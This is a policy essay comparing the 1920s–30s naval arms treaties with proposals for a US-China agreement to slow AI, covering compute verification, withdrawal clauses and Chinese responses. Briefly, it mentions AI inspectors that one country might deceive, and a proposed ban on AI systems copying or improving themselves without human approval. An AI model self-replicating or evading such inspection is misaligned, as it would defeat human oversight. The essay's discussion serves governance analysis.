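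**Satellites and power records** can help find undeclared data centres. Large ones need substations and cooling equipment, and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. A site with 1,000 chips draws only 1.5 megawatts, no more than a large hospital might, yet it could reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Observation from outside is therefore much better suited to checking a limit on national chip stocks than a low cap on training runs.

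Intelligence agencies already have the necessary satellites, but they would have to direct more of them at computing. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign computing power as they track nuclear material, by combining satellite images with intercepted communications, human sources and supply-chain records. It expects the agencies to do much of the checking if governments make a deal before better methods are ready. Such monitoring does not need China's permission, so it is the closest equivalent to what naval attachés did.

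### What the chips are doing

Knowing where the chips are does not show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. IFP describes four ways to find out, but says none is mature.

**Meters in data centres** would record limited data, such as how much power the machines draw, and send the other side only a conclusion about the type of work. Training usually keeps many chips busy in step with one another, whereas the load from serving customers rises and falls. But training by trial and error may look much like serving customers, and a developer could also disguise a training run by adding useless work. IFP suggests a prize for anyone who can classify work reliably from such data, which shows that the method is still far from use.

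With **on-chip reporting**, a secure part of each chip would keep a record of the chip's work and sign it cryptographically, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Nvidia already sells chips with a security system called Confidential Computing, but IFP thinks verification would need more robust versions. A chip's owner keeps it in a private building and can attack it with any tool available. Older chips without the feature would remain in use for years, and China would be unlikely to trust a reporting system designed by an American company.

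In theory, a cryptographic proof could avoid the need for trust by letting the developer show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or its data. At present, such proofs take too much computing to be practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* roughly estimates that producing one would take 500,000 times as much computing as the work itself, so proving what one chip had done in an hour would take that chip 57 years. Earlier proof systems also failed to hide the model's architecture, which companies regard as a trade secret.

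**Spot checks** would be much cheaper. A developer would keep a record of its work, and a trusted machine would repeat a few randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results matched. If a share *f* of the recorded pieces is false and the machine repeats *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the record is false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. If only 0.1 per cent is false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000. Spot checks can show with modest effort that a record is correct, but not that it is complete. Work done on a hidden chip never enters the record, so spot checks cannot find it. They therefore depend on an accurate count of chips.

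**AI inspectors** would read sensitive records inside the data centre, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then lose their memory of the records. This could solve much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, but both countries would have to trust the same AI model. The country that understood the model better might be able to deceive it or get extra information out of it.

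Speed matters for all these methods. The London treaty let a navy report a new keel up to a month after laying it, which was a short time compared with building a cruiser. If an AI agreement allowed the same delay, a developer could start and finish a 12-day training run before the report was due. Daley points out that a system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

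### How good the methods are

Monitoring chips reveals little about how efficiently a developer uses them. People inside the company are the best source for this.

**Embedded evaluators** are the first step of the plan Amodei published in September. Outside specialists, such as the research group METR, would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic, which he runs, has committed to the idea. Leicht and Singer call embedded evaluators the most obvious way to check companies' compliance.

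Evaluators could learn a great deal about a company's methods, though staff might still hide a project from them. Companies within a single country can start using evaluators now, but it is much harder to imagine China and the United States letting each other's officials read their laboratories' internal messages. Each government could instead accept reports from the other's domestic evaluators, but it would then have to trust people subject to its rival's laws.

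**Whistleblowers** can reveal what evaluators and sensors miss. Scher and colleagues would rely on them and on interviews with researchers to enforce a ban on dangerous research. In Iraq, Saddam's son-in-law fled after a family dispute, and his defection exposed much that inspectors had not found, including hidden parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological one. Nobody can arrange such a defection in advance, however. American law could protect employees who report a violation, as IFP recommends, but a Chinese researcher who reported one to foreigners would run a far greater risk.

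### What a fixed ratio needs

The table shows how much the parties would have to verify under each kind of limit that an AI agreement might use.

| What the agreement limits | Number of chips | What the chips are doing | How good the methods are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's chip stock | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Each country's research compute | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Size of training runs | Needed, to rule out hidden clusters | Needed | Only to adjust the cap |
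| Speed of progress | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A fixed ratio of chip stocks is the least demanding limit to check, and the count need not be very accurate. If the declared ratio is nine to one in America's favour and the American estimate of China's stock could be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction, the true ratio is between 7.5 and 11.3 to one. The United States would still be far ahead. With the same margin of error in 1922, Japan's true strength could have been anywhere between 48 and 72 per cent of America's, a much wider range than the ten percentage points the two navies had argued over. An AI agreement that let China come closer to parity would therefore require a more accurate count.

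Many specialists think verification is still too immature for governments to rely on. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on its technical side, and Leicht and Singer call the science "nascent". Without better tools, IFP warns, governments would have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and pacing could become a euphemism for a pause. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, and a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. Such work can take a long time. According to Daley, scientists spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests before governments adopted them in a treaty.

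The objection is strong against limits on research compute or training runs, but weaker against a coarse limit on chips. Scher and colleagues consider it practical to verify where chips are. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre list restrictions on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify limits on military AI, and they note that several US-Soviet nuclear agreements relied on each side's own intelligence instead of inspections. To change a nine-to-one ratio much, China would have to conceal whole data centres, which would be more like hiding a battleship than misstating a cruiser's draught.

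Governments, rather than engineers, would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every hidden rack of chips as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

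A more basic problem is that a fixed ratio of chips would not by itself slow AI down, because both countries could comply while using every chip they owned for research. They could agree to slow down by switching off some of their data centres, which would not require knowing what each chip was used for. Satellites could detect whether a large site had gone cold, but the agreement would also take chips away from hospitals and businesses.

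If the chips stayed on, China would have more to fear than the United States from a secret return to research. Washington could be sure from a count of chips that it was still ahead, but Beijing could not use the count to check whether American companies had slowed down.

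## Withdrawal and escape clauses

Japan left the Washington treaty legally. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would continue until any party ended it with two years' notice, but it could not end before 31 December 1936. One party's notice ended it for all five, so no country could free itself while its rivals stayed bound. The parties also had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

### Ways to leave and ways to exceed a limit

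Other clauses let a party exceed its limits while the treaty stayed in force. An escalator clause allows this when another country's naval construction threatens the party. The three naval treaties contained the following withdrawal clauses and exceptions.

| Provision | What triggered it | What a party could do | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, Article XXI | A change that affected its naval security | Call a conference to amend the treaty by agreement | None set |
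| Washington, Article XXII | A war that affected its naval security | Suspend most of its obligations until the war ended | None after notice |
| Washington, Article XXIII | Nothing | End the treaty for everyone | Two years |
| London 1930, Article 21 | New building by a country outside the tonnage limits | Raise its own tonnage | None after notice |
| London 1936, Article 6 | Cruiser building by any country | Build larger cruisers than the treaty otherwise allowed | Four months for each ship |
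| London 1936, Article 25 | An outsider's ship above the size limits | Exceed the limits as far as its security required | Three months |
| London 1936, Article 26 | Any other change that affected its security | Change its building programme for that year, within the limits | Three months |

Under Article XXI of the Washington treaty, a party that felt threatened in peacetime could demand a conference, but any amendment required the other parties' consent. If they refused, the threatened party's only lawful way out was to end the whole treaty.

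The London treaty of 1930 added a step short of withdrawal for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy had not accepted its tonnage limits, and Britain in particular had to consider what they might build. According to the treaty text on NavWeaps, a party that felt threatened by new ships from a country outside the limits had to tell the other parties how much tonnage it would add and why, but it did not need their permission. The others could then increase their own tonnage in the same class proportionately.

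This clause would have raised the ceilings but kept the ratio. Suppose French building had led Britain to add 10 per cent to its heavy cruisers, or 14,680 tons. The United States could then have added 18,000 tons and Japan 10,840. Japan would still have had 60 per cent of the American tonnage, but its gap with the United States would have grown from 71,600 tons to 78,760.

The 1936 treaty had the most escape clauses but no general right to withdraw before it expired at the end of 1942. According to the text from H.M. Stationery Office, a party that wanted to use Article 25 had to state exactly how far it would depart from the limits. The parties then had three months to keep the departures as small as possible. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances, but another member's building within the limits did not count. Under such a rule, Japan could not have used the American shipbuilding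 law of 1934 as a pretext for departing from the limits, because the law only brought the US Navy up to its treaty strength.

### From the talks of 1934 to the walkout

At the London talks in late 1934, Japan asked for a common upper limit, the same ceiling on total tonnage for each of the three main navies. For capital ships, a limit at Japan's existing ceiling would have required the United States and Britain to give up 210,000 tons each, while a limit at their ceiling would have let Japan build 210,000 tons more. Saito Hiroshi, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, said that Japan would discard half its navy in return for a common limit, according to *Japan to Act*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

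The Americans objected that equal fleets would not make the two countries equally secure. By the American planners' rule, a fleet of ten units would reach the western Pacific with the strength of seven. Under Lanchester's square law, it would then lose to ten Japanese units, about seven of which would remain afloat. A Japanese fleet that crossed to Hawaii would have been similarly weakened. Equal fleets might therefore have protected both countries at home, but the United States could no longer have expected to relieve the Philippines.

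The Japanese ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, had publicly rejected any promise to build below the common limit, but he was more flexible in private. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), the British foreign secretary, John Simon, told the Americans on 23 November that Matsudaira was sure Japan would never build up to the limit if the others accepted parity in principle. Simon said Matsudaira also thought, unofficially, that Japan would want to keep the freeze on Pacific bases. Japan would thus have escaped the ratio while keeping the main concession it had received for accepting it.

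Matsudaira also asked whether Japan had to end the treaty alone. Simon took this as a request for Britain to join in, and refused. He pointed out that nothing obliged Japan to give notice before the end of the year. Waiting would have done Japan little harm, since each month's delay would have kept the treaty in force only one month longer. Norman Davis, the American negotiator, had heard that Matsudaira also sounded out the French, without success, about giving notice together with Italy.

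The British and Americans disagreed about how to treat Japan, which was about to leave. The American government wanted to send the Japanese delegates home "with nothing in their pockets", because Japanese militarists would present any concession as a victory. Robert Craigie, the British negotiator who had worked on the 1930 compromise, thought an open Anglo-American front would weaken Japanese moderates. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, believed the delegates mainly needed to show that they had stood their ground to the end. Neither approach had much chance by then, since the Japanese navy had opposed renewal for four years.

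Saito delivered the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and that it had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, replied the same day. In his *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934), he stressed that the treaty would bind all its signatories for another two years, which left time to negotiate.

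The conference that followed took only a few weeks of that time. On 15 January 1936, according to *Impasse Reached* in Papers Past, Admiral Nagano Osami again proposed the common upper limit, the other delegations explained their objections, and the Japanese withdrew. The remaining delegations arranged to resume work the next day. *Naval Policy*, also in Papers Past, reported that a Japanese spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the others.

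According to a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reproduced in the online archive ibiblio, every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to renew the ratios, but France and Italy let Japan take the blame for ending them.

### A new treaty and a secret battleship

The treaty of March 1936 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would revert to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept the smaller calibre by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, as the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* documents. The United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already designed its ships for the 14-inch limit, and it kept the weaker guns because a change would have delayed the ships by about 18 months.

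In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with nine 18.1-inch guns. Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* says the Japanese navy had begun designing battleships far above the treaty limits as soon as Japan announced its withdrawal. The treaties did not prohibit design work, so Japan could use the notice period to prepare to build.

Britain, the United States and France soon grew suspicious, and on 5 February 1938 they asked Japan whether it was keeping to the 1936 limits. *Text of Notes* in Papers Past reports that the British wanted an answer by 20 February, and that without a satisfactory one the three governments would assume Japan was building larger ships. According to Hansard (1938), the official record of debates, Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the reply came on 12 February. Japan would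 neither disclose its plans nor discuss new limits on tonnage and guns. *Japan's Naval Policy* in Papers Past quotes a navy spokesman who called rumours of 42,000-ton battleships "groundless", but the ships Japan was building were half as heavy again.

The United States invoked the escalator clause around the end of March. *Navy Strength*, in Papers Past, reports that Japanese naval circles responded that Japan might now have to build bigger ships, but Japan had already begun two.

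After three months of talks, the United States, Britain and France raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament on 30 June that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard. Germany signed a similar agreement the same day. Italy, which had refused to sign the original treaty, accepted the new limit in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

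The clause worked in one respect, since the members responded jointly to Japan, which was outside the treaty, and still had a limit afterwards. But setting an adequate limit depended on intelligence they lacked. They didn't know how large Japan's new battleships were, and the limit they chose was about 19,000 tons too low to match the *Yamato*. Zimm notes that even in 1942 American intelligence put the ship at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

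### What leaving brought Japan

Japan's position improved slightly for a few years and then became much worse. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 allowed Japan 763,050 tons and the United States 1,186,200, a ratio of 64 per cent. The actual ratio in 1936 was closer to 70 per cent because the United States had not yet built up to its limits. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that Japan's combat tonnage passed one million by 1940, which made its navy stronger than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined. Both countries, however, had large forces in other oceans.

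ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a post-war account of Japanese naval planning, gives the navy's own forecasts. The table sets them beside the earlier ratios.

| Date or basis | Japanese strength as share of American |
|---|---|
| Full treaty entitlements | 64% |
| Overall tonnage in 1936 | About 70% |
| Late 1941, all warships | About 70% |
| Late 1941, ships able to fight | About 75% |
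| Forecast for 1943 | About 50% at best |
| Forecast for 1944 | 30% or less |

After five years without limits, Japan was therefore at most 11 percentage points above what the treaties had allowed, and its navy expected to lose that gain within two years. Congress had raised the US Navy's authorised strength by about a fifth in 1938. In the summer of 1940, after Germany defeated France, it voted for a "two-ocean navy", which Zimm describes as doubling the fleet's tonnage. By February 1941 it had authorised 368 new combat ships.

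On 1 December 1941 the United States had 82 surface warships under construction and Japan had 21. The Americans were building twice as many battleships as Japan and nearly five times as many destroyers. The Japanese navy estimated that, including planned ships, the American total was more than 1.9 million tons and its own was less than 320,000. It planned to complete 130,000 tons a year and thought that even 200,000 would be difficult. It believed the Americans could build five or six times as fast without much trouble. It also expected them to make 47,900 aircraft in 1942, when the Japanese navy would get 4,000.

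These forecasts became an argument for war. Nagano, who had led the walkout in 1936, was chief of the Naval General Staff by 1941. On 4 November he told the Supreme Military Council that Japan had a good chance in the opening campaigns if it attacked in early December. Three days earlier, the navy minister, Shimada Shigetaro, had warned that he had little confidence in victory if the war went into a third year. This resembles the danger Powell described, in which a large and rapid shift in power leads the declining side to fight early. Besides the fleet ratio, Japan faced pressure from an American freeze on its assets, which had cut off most of its oil.

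Japan left the treaties even though an open race favoured the United States, but the American advantage was harder to see in 1934. The United States had neglected its navy for a decade, and Zimm attributes its later expansion to Germany and the war in Europe as well as to Japan. A Japanese planner who expected the neglect to continue could reasonably have preferred a race. The moderates in the Japanese navy made the better long-term forecast because they based it on American industry rather than on recent votes in Congress.

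R Street draws a different lesson, that the treaty "favored the party willing to defect". In its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted building, while the other powers had reorganised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. But Japan only gave notice in 1934. It remained bound until the end of 1936, although some of its ships were over their weight limits, and the other powers were freed from the ratio at the same time. Japan began building the *Yamato* ten months after the limits ended.

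The argument is stronger for the design of individual ships. The first new American and British battleships were close to the 35,000-ton limit, a little over half the weight of the *Yamato*. But the *Yamato*'s size did not make up for Japan's smaller number of battleships. Zimm calculates that in the second half of 1942, even after Pearl Harbor, the United States could have sent fifteen battleships against Japan's eleven. American carrier aircraft sank both the *Yamato* and its sister ship, and neither fought an American battleship.

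Japan's experience suggests that a country benefits from leaving a treaty only if it can win the race that follows. In 1934 the United States was the country that could win a naval race, and it could probably win an AI race too, because it has nine times China's compute.

### How much warning notice would give in AI

A notice period gives enough warning if the notice, plus the time the withdrawing side then needs to build its weapons, is at least as long as the other side needs to respond. Under the naval treaties, it was much longer. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the *Yamato*, which took four years to build, entered service seven years later, in December 1941. The United States ordered the first of its 45,000-ton battleships, the *Iowa*, in 1939 and had it in service by early 1943. If the United States had reacted as soon as Japan gave notice, it could have had comparable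 ships before the *Yamato* was finished.

AI developers could move much faster. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about four months. A run of that size would be a thousand times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Smaller experiments could restart within days, because the chips, buildings and staff would still be there.

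The other side could restart just as quickly, so the outcome would depend on how many chips each had been holding back. Suppose an agreement caps research at half a unit of compute in each country, while the United States has nine units in total and China has one. By Parrack's rough square-root rule, China would do research 1.4 times as fast if it used all its compute, and the United States 4.2 times as fast. The table shows what happens if one side resumes and the other takes three months to respond, on the optimistic assumption that every chip can switch to research.

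| Who resumes first | Lead gained in three months, at the capped pace | After the other side responds |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2 months of progress | The United States makes up the loss in about two weeks |
| United States | 9.7 months of progress | The American lead grows by another 2.8 months each month |

The United States could safely let China leave without notice, but China would need as much warning as possible of an American departure. Notice would help China only if it could use the time to obtain chips or protect itself in some other way. American shipyards could use two years of warning to build battleships, whereas China's chip factories might add little in that time.

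Ships and AI chips differ largely in what happens to them during a pause. The 1930 treaty required navies to sink or break up the ships they scrapped, after removing their guns and machinery. It made an exception for the battlecruiser *Hiei*, which Japan could keep for training if it removed a turret, the main armour belt and enough boilers to limit the ship to 18 knots. Japan began rebuilding the *Hiei* as the treaties ended and finished about three years later. The ship fought as a battleship off Guadalcanal in November 1942 and was lost there.

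Chips in a paused data centre would be like the *Hiei* if its guns and boilers had been left in place. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by removing parts that are slow to reinstall, such as the equipment that connects thousands of chips for a large training run. But if the same data centres were also serving customers, those customers would lose their service. Destroying the chips would be closest to the scrapping of warships that Hughes proposed in 1921, though no company would welcome it.

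A pause in training would also leave chip factories running unless the agreement covered them. The naval treaties did not allow such stockpiling. A navy could start building only enough tonnage to reach its limit or replace ships near the end of their permitted life. If both chip stocks doubled every year during a two-year notice period while the research cap stayed in force, the United States would end with 36 units and China with four. When the cap lifted, American research would speed up 8.5-fold and Chinese research 2.8-fold. Both jumps would be twice as large as those after an immediate collapse. The two years' notice that worked for battleships could therefore make the end of an AI agreement more dangerous, unless deliveries of new chips stopped when a party gave notice.

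### Departures and outsiders under the AI proposals

Scher and colleagues rely more on pressuring countries that pursue superintelligence than on letting members escalate in response. A coalition led by the United States and China could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against those countries, and would disrupt their work if necessary. A member that left and resumed dangerous training would presumably face the same treatment. Leaving would then be far riskier than it was for Japan in 1936, when the worst consequence it faced was a naval arms race.

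Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, would deter either side from leaving by letting each disable or destroy the other's chips. This could work faster than any notice period, but both countries could lose hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars over a false alarm or a disputed violation. R Street wants to avoid the problem by having the United States sign no binding agreement and limit itself to dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis communication.

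Whether an AI agreement should have an escalator clause depends on what the slowdown is for. A larger American battleship was a sensible response to a larger Japanese one because it did not endanger its own crew. If governments slow AI down mainly because they fear a rival's weapons or cyberattacks, they can likewise respond to an outsider's model by matching it. If they fear losing control of any sufficiently capable model, training one of their own would add to the danger. Scher and colleagues hold the second view, which explains why they would rather stop an outsider than catch up with it.

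Outsiders would probably test a US-China agreement fairly soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits worldwide, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By comparison, Japan accepted naval ratios for fourteen years, and in that time no country outside the Washington treaty built a fleet that threatened its members' lead.

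The closest AI equivalent of Article 25 would be a clause triggered when a non-member trained a model above the cap. But the size of a training run is easier to keep secret than the size of a battleship, and companies seldom publish it. As in the notes of February 1938, members could ask about the size, set a deadline for an answer, and treat a refusal as evidence that the model exceeded the cap. They could also test the model once it was available. The three-month wait before responding would have to be shorter, since a non-member could train another model in that time.

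Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would make a trigger harder to write. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight, and training each took more than the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues would allow. If the trigger covered every downloadable model above that ceiling, it would have been met before anyone signed. Negotiators would have to list existing models as exceptions, as the naval treaties did with the *Hood*, or set the trigger at a higher level of capability.

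They would also have to decide whose releases counted. The two models come from China and the United States, so an open-weight release would most likely come from a company in a member country. If any release counted, a government could let one of its own companies publish a model and then cite it as a reason to exceed the cap. The agreement would need an exclusion like the one in Article 26, so that no member could claim an exemption because of a release it had allowed.

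A temporary exemption would make little sense after an open-weight release. An outsider could scrap a battleship in exchange for a return to the old limit, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the members responded by raising a common training cap, the United States and China would still have the same limit. But if they raised chip limits in proportion, as the 1930 treaty did with tonnage, each 10 per cent increase would add 0.9 units to the United States' limit and 0.1 to China's. China would then fall further behind in absolute terms every time an outsider broke the limit.

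## Terms on which the weaker party might stay

Nobody has yet offered China terms for an AI slowdown, so the recorded Chinese reactions are to American essays, speeches and accusations. Most are hostile, but official statements leave more room for an agreement than state media commentary does.

### What Chinese officials and commentators have replied

Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, took this as a rejection of a slowdown. But Guo was attacking the way Americans were arguing, and he did not address any particular limit in the quoted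 remarks.

The commerce ministry may not have been responding to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried nearly the same words two days before the essay appeared, in a ministry statement about American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The ministry defended distillation as common practice, accused the United States of wanting a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures. It also said that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. A fixed ratio would openly contradict the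 condition of equality.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, argues that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse any moratorium share the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that no company would really do so itself. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, another industry observer, more specifically criticised Amodei for asking Washington to restrict China's chips, computing power and models while accepting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. These commentators do not speak for the government, though the paper is unlikely to print arguments that the government dislikes.

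Some prominent Chinese scientists favour limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western scientists in proposing red lines for AI. One would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. This is close to the ban on full recursive self-improvement that Amodei now wants in American law.

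The Chinese government has also accepted some rules. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and makes developers submit their models for safety and content reviews before release (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy. China seems willing to accept rules for AI if it helps write them.

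In the September exchange with Leicht, Singer attributed China's refusal to slow down to current geopolitics and thought that danger signs in its own models could lead China to reconsider. But Hajdari reports that many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and concentrate on raw capability. A laboratory that studies its models less closely will probably find fewer warning signs, so China might not reconsider until after an accident.

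American sceptics disagree about what China wants. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China has long refused to accept substantive arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. CFR's account of the 2024 talks under President Biden suggests a simpler motive, which is relief from export controls on chips. American experts outlined shared risks at those talks, while Chinese diplomats complained about the controls.

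### Threats, controls, dialogue or reassurance

Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal in which both countries slow down. In the earlier model of compliance, a laggard keeps to a treaty if its benefit from the treaty, *a*, exceeds its payoff from a race, *p*, by a large enough margin. A threat to cut trade with China if it races lowers *p*.

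The effect need not be large. In the example of the laggard that had grown restless after ten years, the margin had fallen to 0.8, but the laggard needed about 1.05 to stay if the other side took four periods to detect cheating. A credible threat of losing another 0.25 per period would keep it in the treaty, and so would an added benefit of 0.25 from the treaty. The two are equivalent in the model.

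They would differ in practice. A threat gives China a reason to depend less on American trade, and the threat weakens as that dependence falls. Carrying it out would also hurt the United States, and China can retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. In 1921 Hughes's hint about France's debts won a concession only on battleships, which France was in no hurry to build. AI matters far more to China than battleships did to France. George Chen, a consultant whom Forlini quotes, says that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power.

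Amodei would coordinate with China but keep restricting its supply of chips whether or not it agrees. Stan quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He has also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The argument is that its lead is what allows the United States to slow down. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. Anthropic made a similar case to the Senate in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

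Xiang's criticism applies if Amodei expects China to accept a general slowdown on these terms. It is weaker against a narrower agreement. According to Forlini, Amodei's minimum is that neither country should use AI to develop biological weapons. China could accept that rule without conceding anything about its rank, and Washington would not have to compensate it.

R Street recommends that the United States hold talks but sign no agreement. Besides the naval treaties, it cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while countries that complied held back. Japan, by contrast, left the naval treaties openly. R Street infers that an agreement favours the cheater when cheating is easy to do and hard to detect. The National Institute for Public Policy adds that American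 law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not.

This objection is serious for any limit that a few people could break in an ordinary laboratory, such as a ban on research into better methods, but weaker for a limit on chips. The 1972 convention had no inspections, and a secret biological weapons programme involves far less equipment than a national stock of AI chips. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, so complying did not require it to give up a programme it still wanted.

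R Street's position is the closest to current policy. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, regards the September summit as a missed opportunity. Trump's team had announced the AI dialogue and a vaguely defined hotline beforehand, and the meeting added no details. Afterwards, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Goddard (2026), in *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, reports that one former Trump official told Politico "there isn't a deal to be had on AI".

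A fourth group thinks that reassurance would achieve more than pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, and that China is not obviously trying to win one, at least in public. China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep describing one. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, which is the opposite of what Goldstein and Salib propose. She notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has already warned that the talks could become another form of containment.

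On this view, the first steps are small. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy would begin by sharing information about risks, without expecting an agreement yet. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share research. Such talks could help if China resists mainly because it suspects American motives, but would help much less if it objects to being in second place, as Goldstein and Salib believe. Japan understood the American position well by 1934 and still wanted parity.

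### Export controls and the Pacific bases

In 1922 the United States made a 60 per cent ratio tolerable to Japan by agreeing not to strengthen its own bases in the western Pacific. An AI agreement that left export controls in place would do nearly the reverse, because it would fix China's rank and also restrict the supplies China needed to reach its own limit.

Controls that apply whether or not China signs lower both *a* and *p*. If they lower both equally, the gap between them stays the same, and China has no more reason to comply than before. Controls that eased only if China signed, and returned if it left, would raise *a* and leave *p* unchanged. They could therefore serve as a bargaining term, but only if Washington were willing to give them up.

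How much the United States would give up by easing chip sales to China would depend on what the agreement limited. If it froze both countries' stocks of chips, China could not add to its total, so the United States could let it buy replacements of equal capacity and lose little, much as it lost little in 1922 by promising not to build bases that Congress was unlikely to fund. If the agreement capped only training runs, freer sales would let China narrow the nine-to-one gap, which would be a large concession. In both cases the United States would take on some risk, because better chips would put China in a stronger position if the agreement collapsed.

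The United States has already traded part of this concession for revenue, without a promise from China to slow down. Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales of AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first asking for 20. In December it announced that it would allow sales of more powerful chips for 25 per cent, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

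China may also value the concession less than its diplomats' complaints suggest. FDD reported that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The companies want the best chips now, while the government also wants a domestic industry to buy from. As that industry improves, access to American chips will give China less reason to cooperate.

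AI Frontiers proposes tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps "a fixed, favorable compute advantage". This would amount to a fixed ratio without a treaty. The United States would set the ratio alone and could change it at will. China would have no treaty to withdraw from, but it would also have no reason to slow down.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to compute governance, the idea behind most proposals for an AI treaty. Chinese officials have seen that idea used against them since 2022, so they could easily see a treaty on compute as an extension of the controls.

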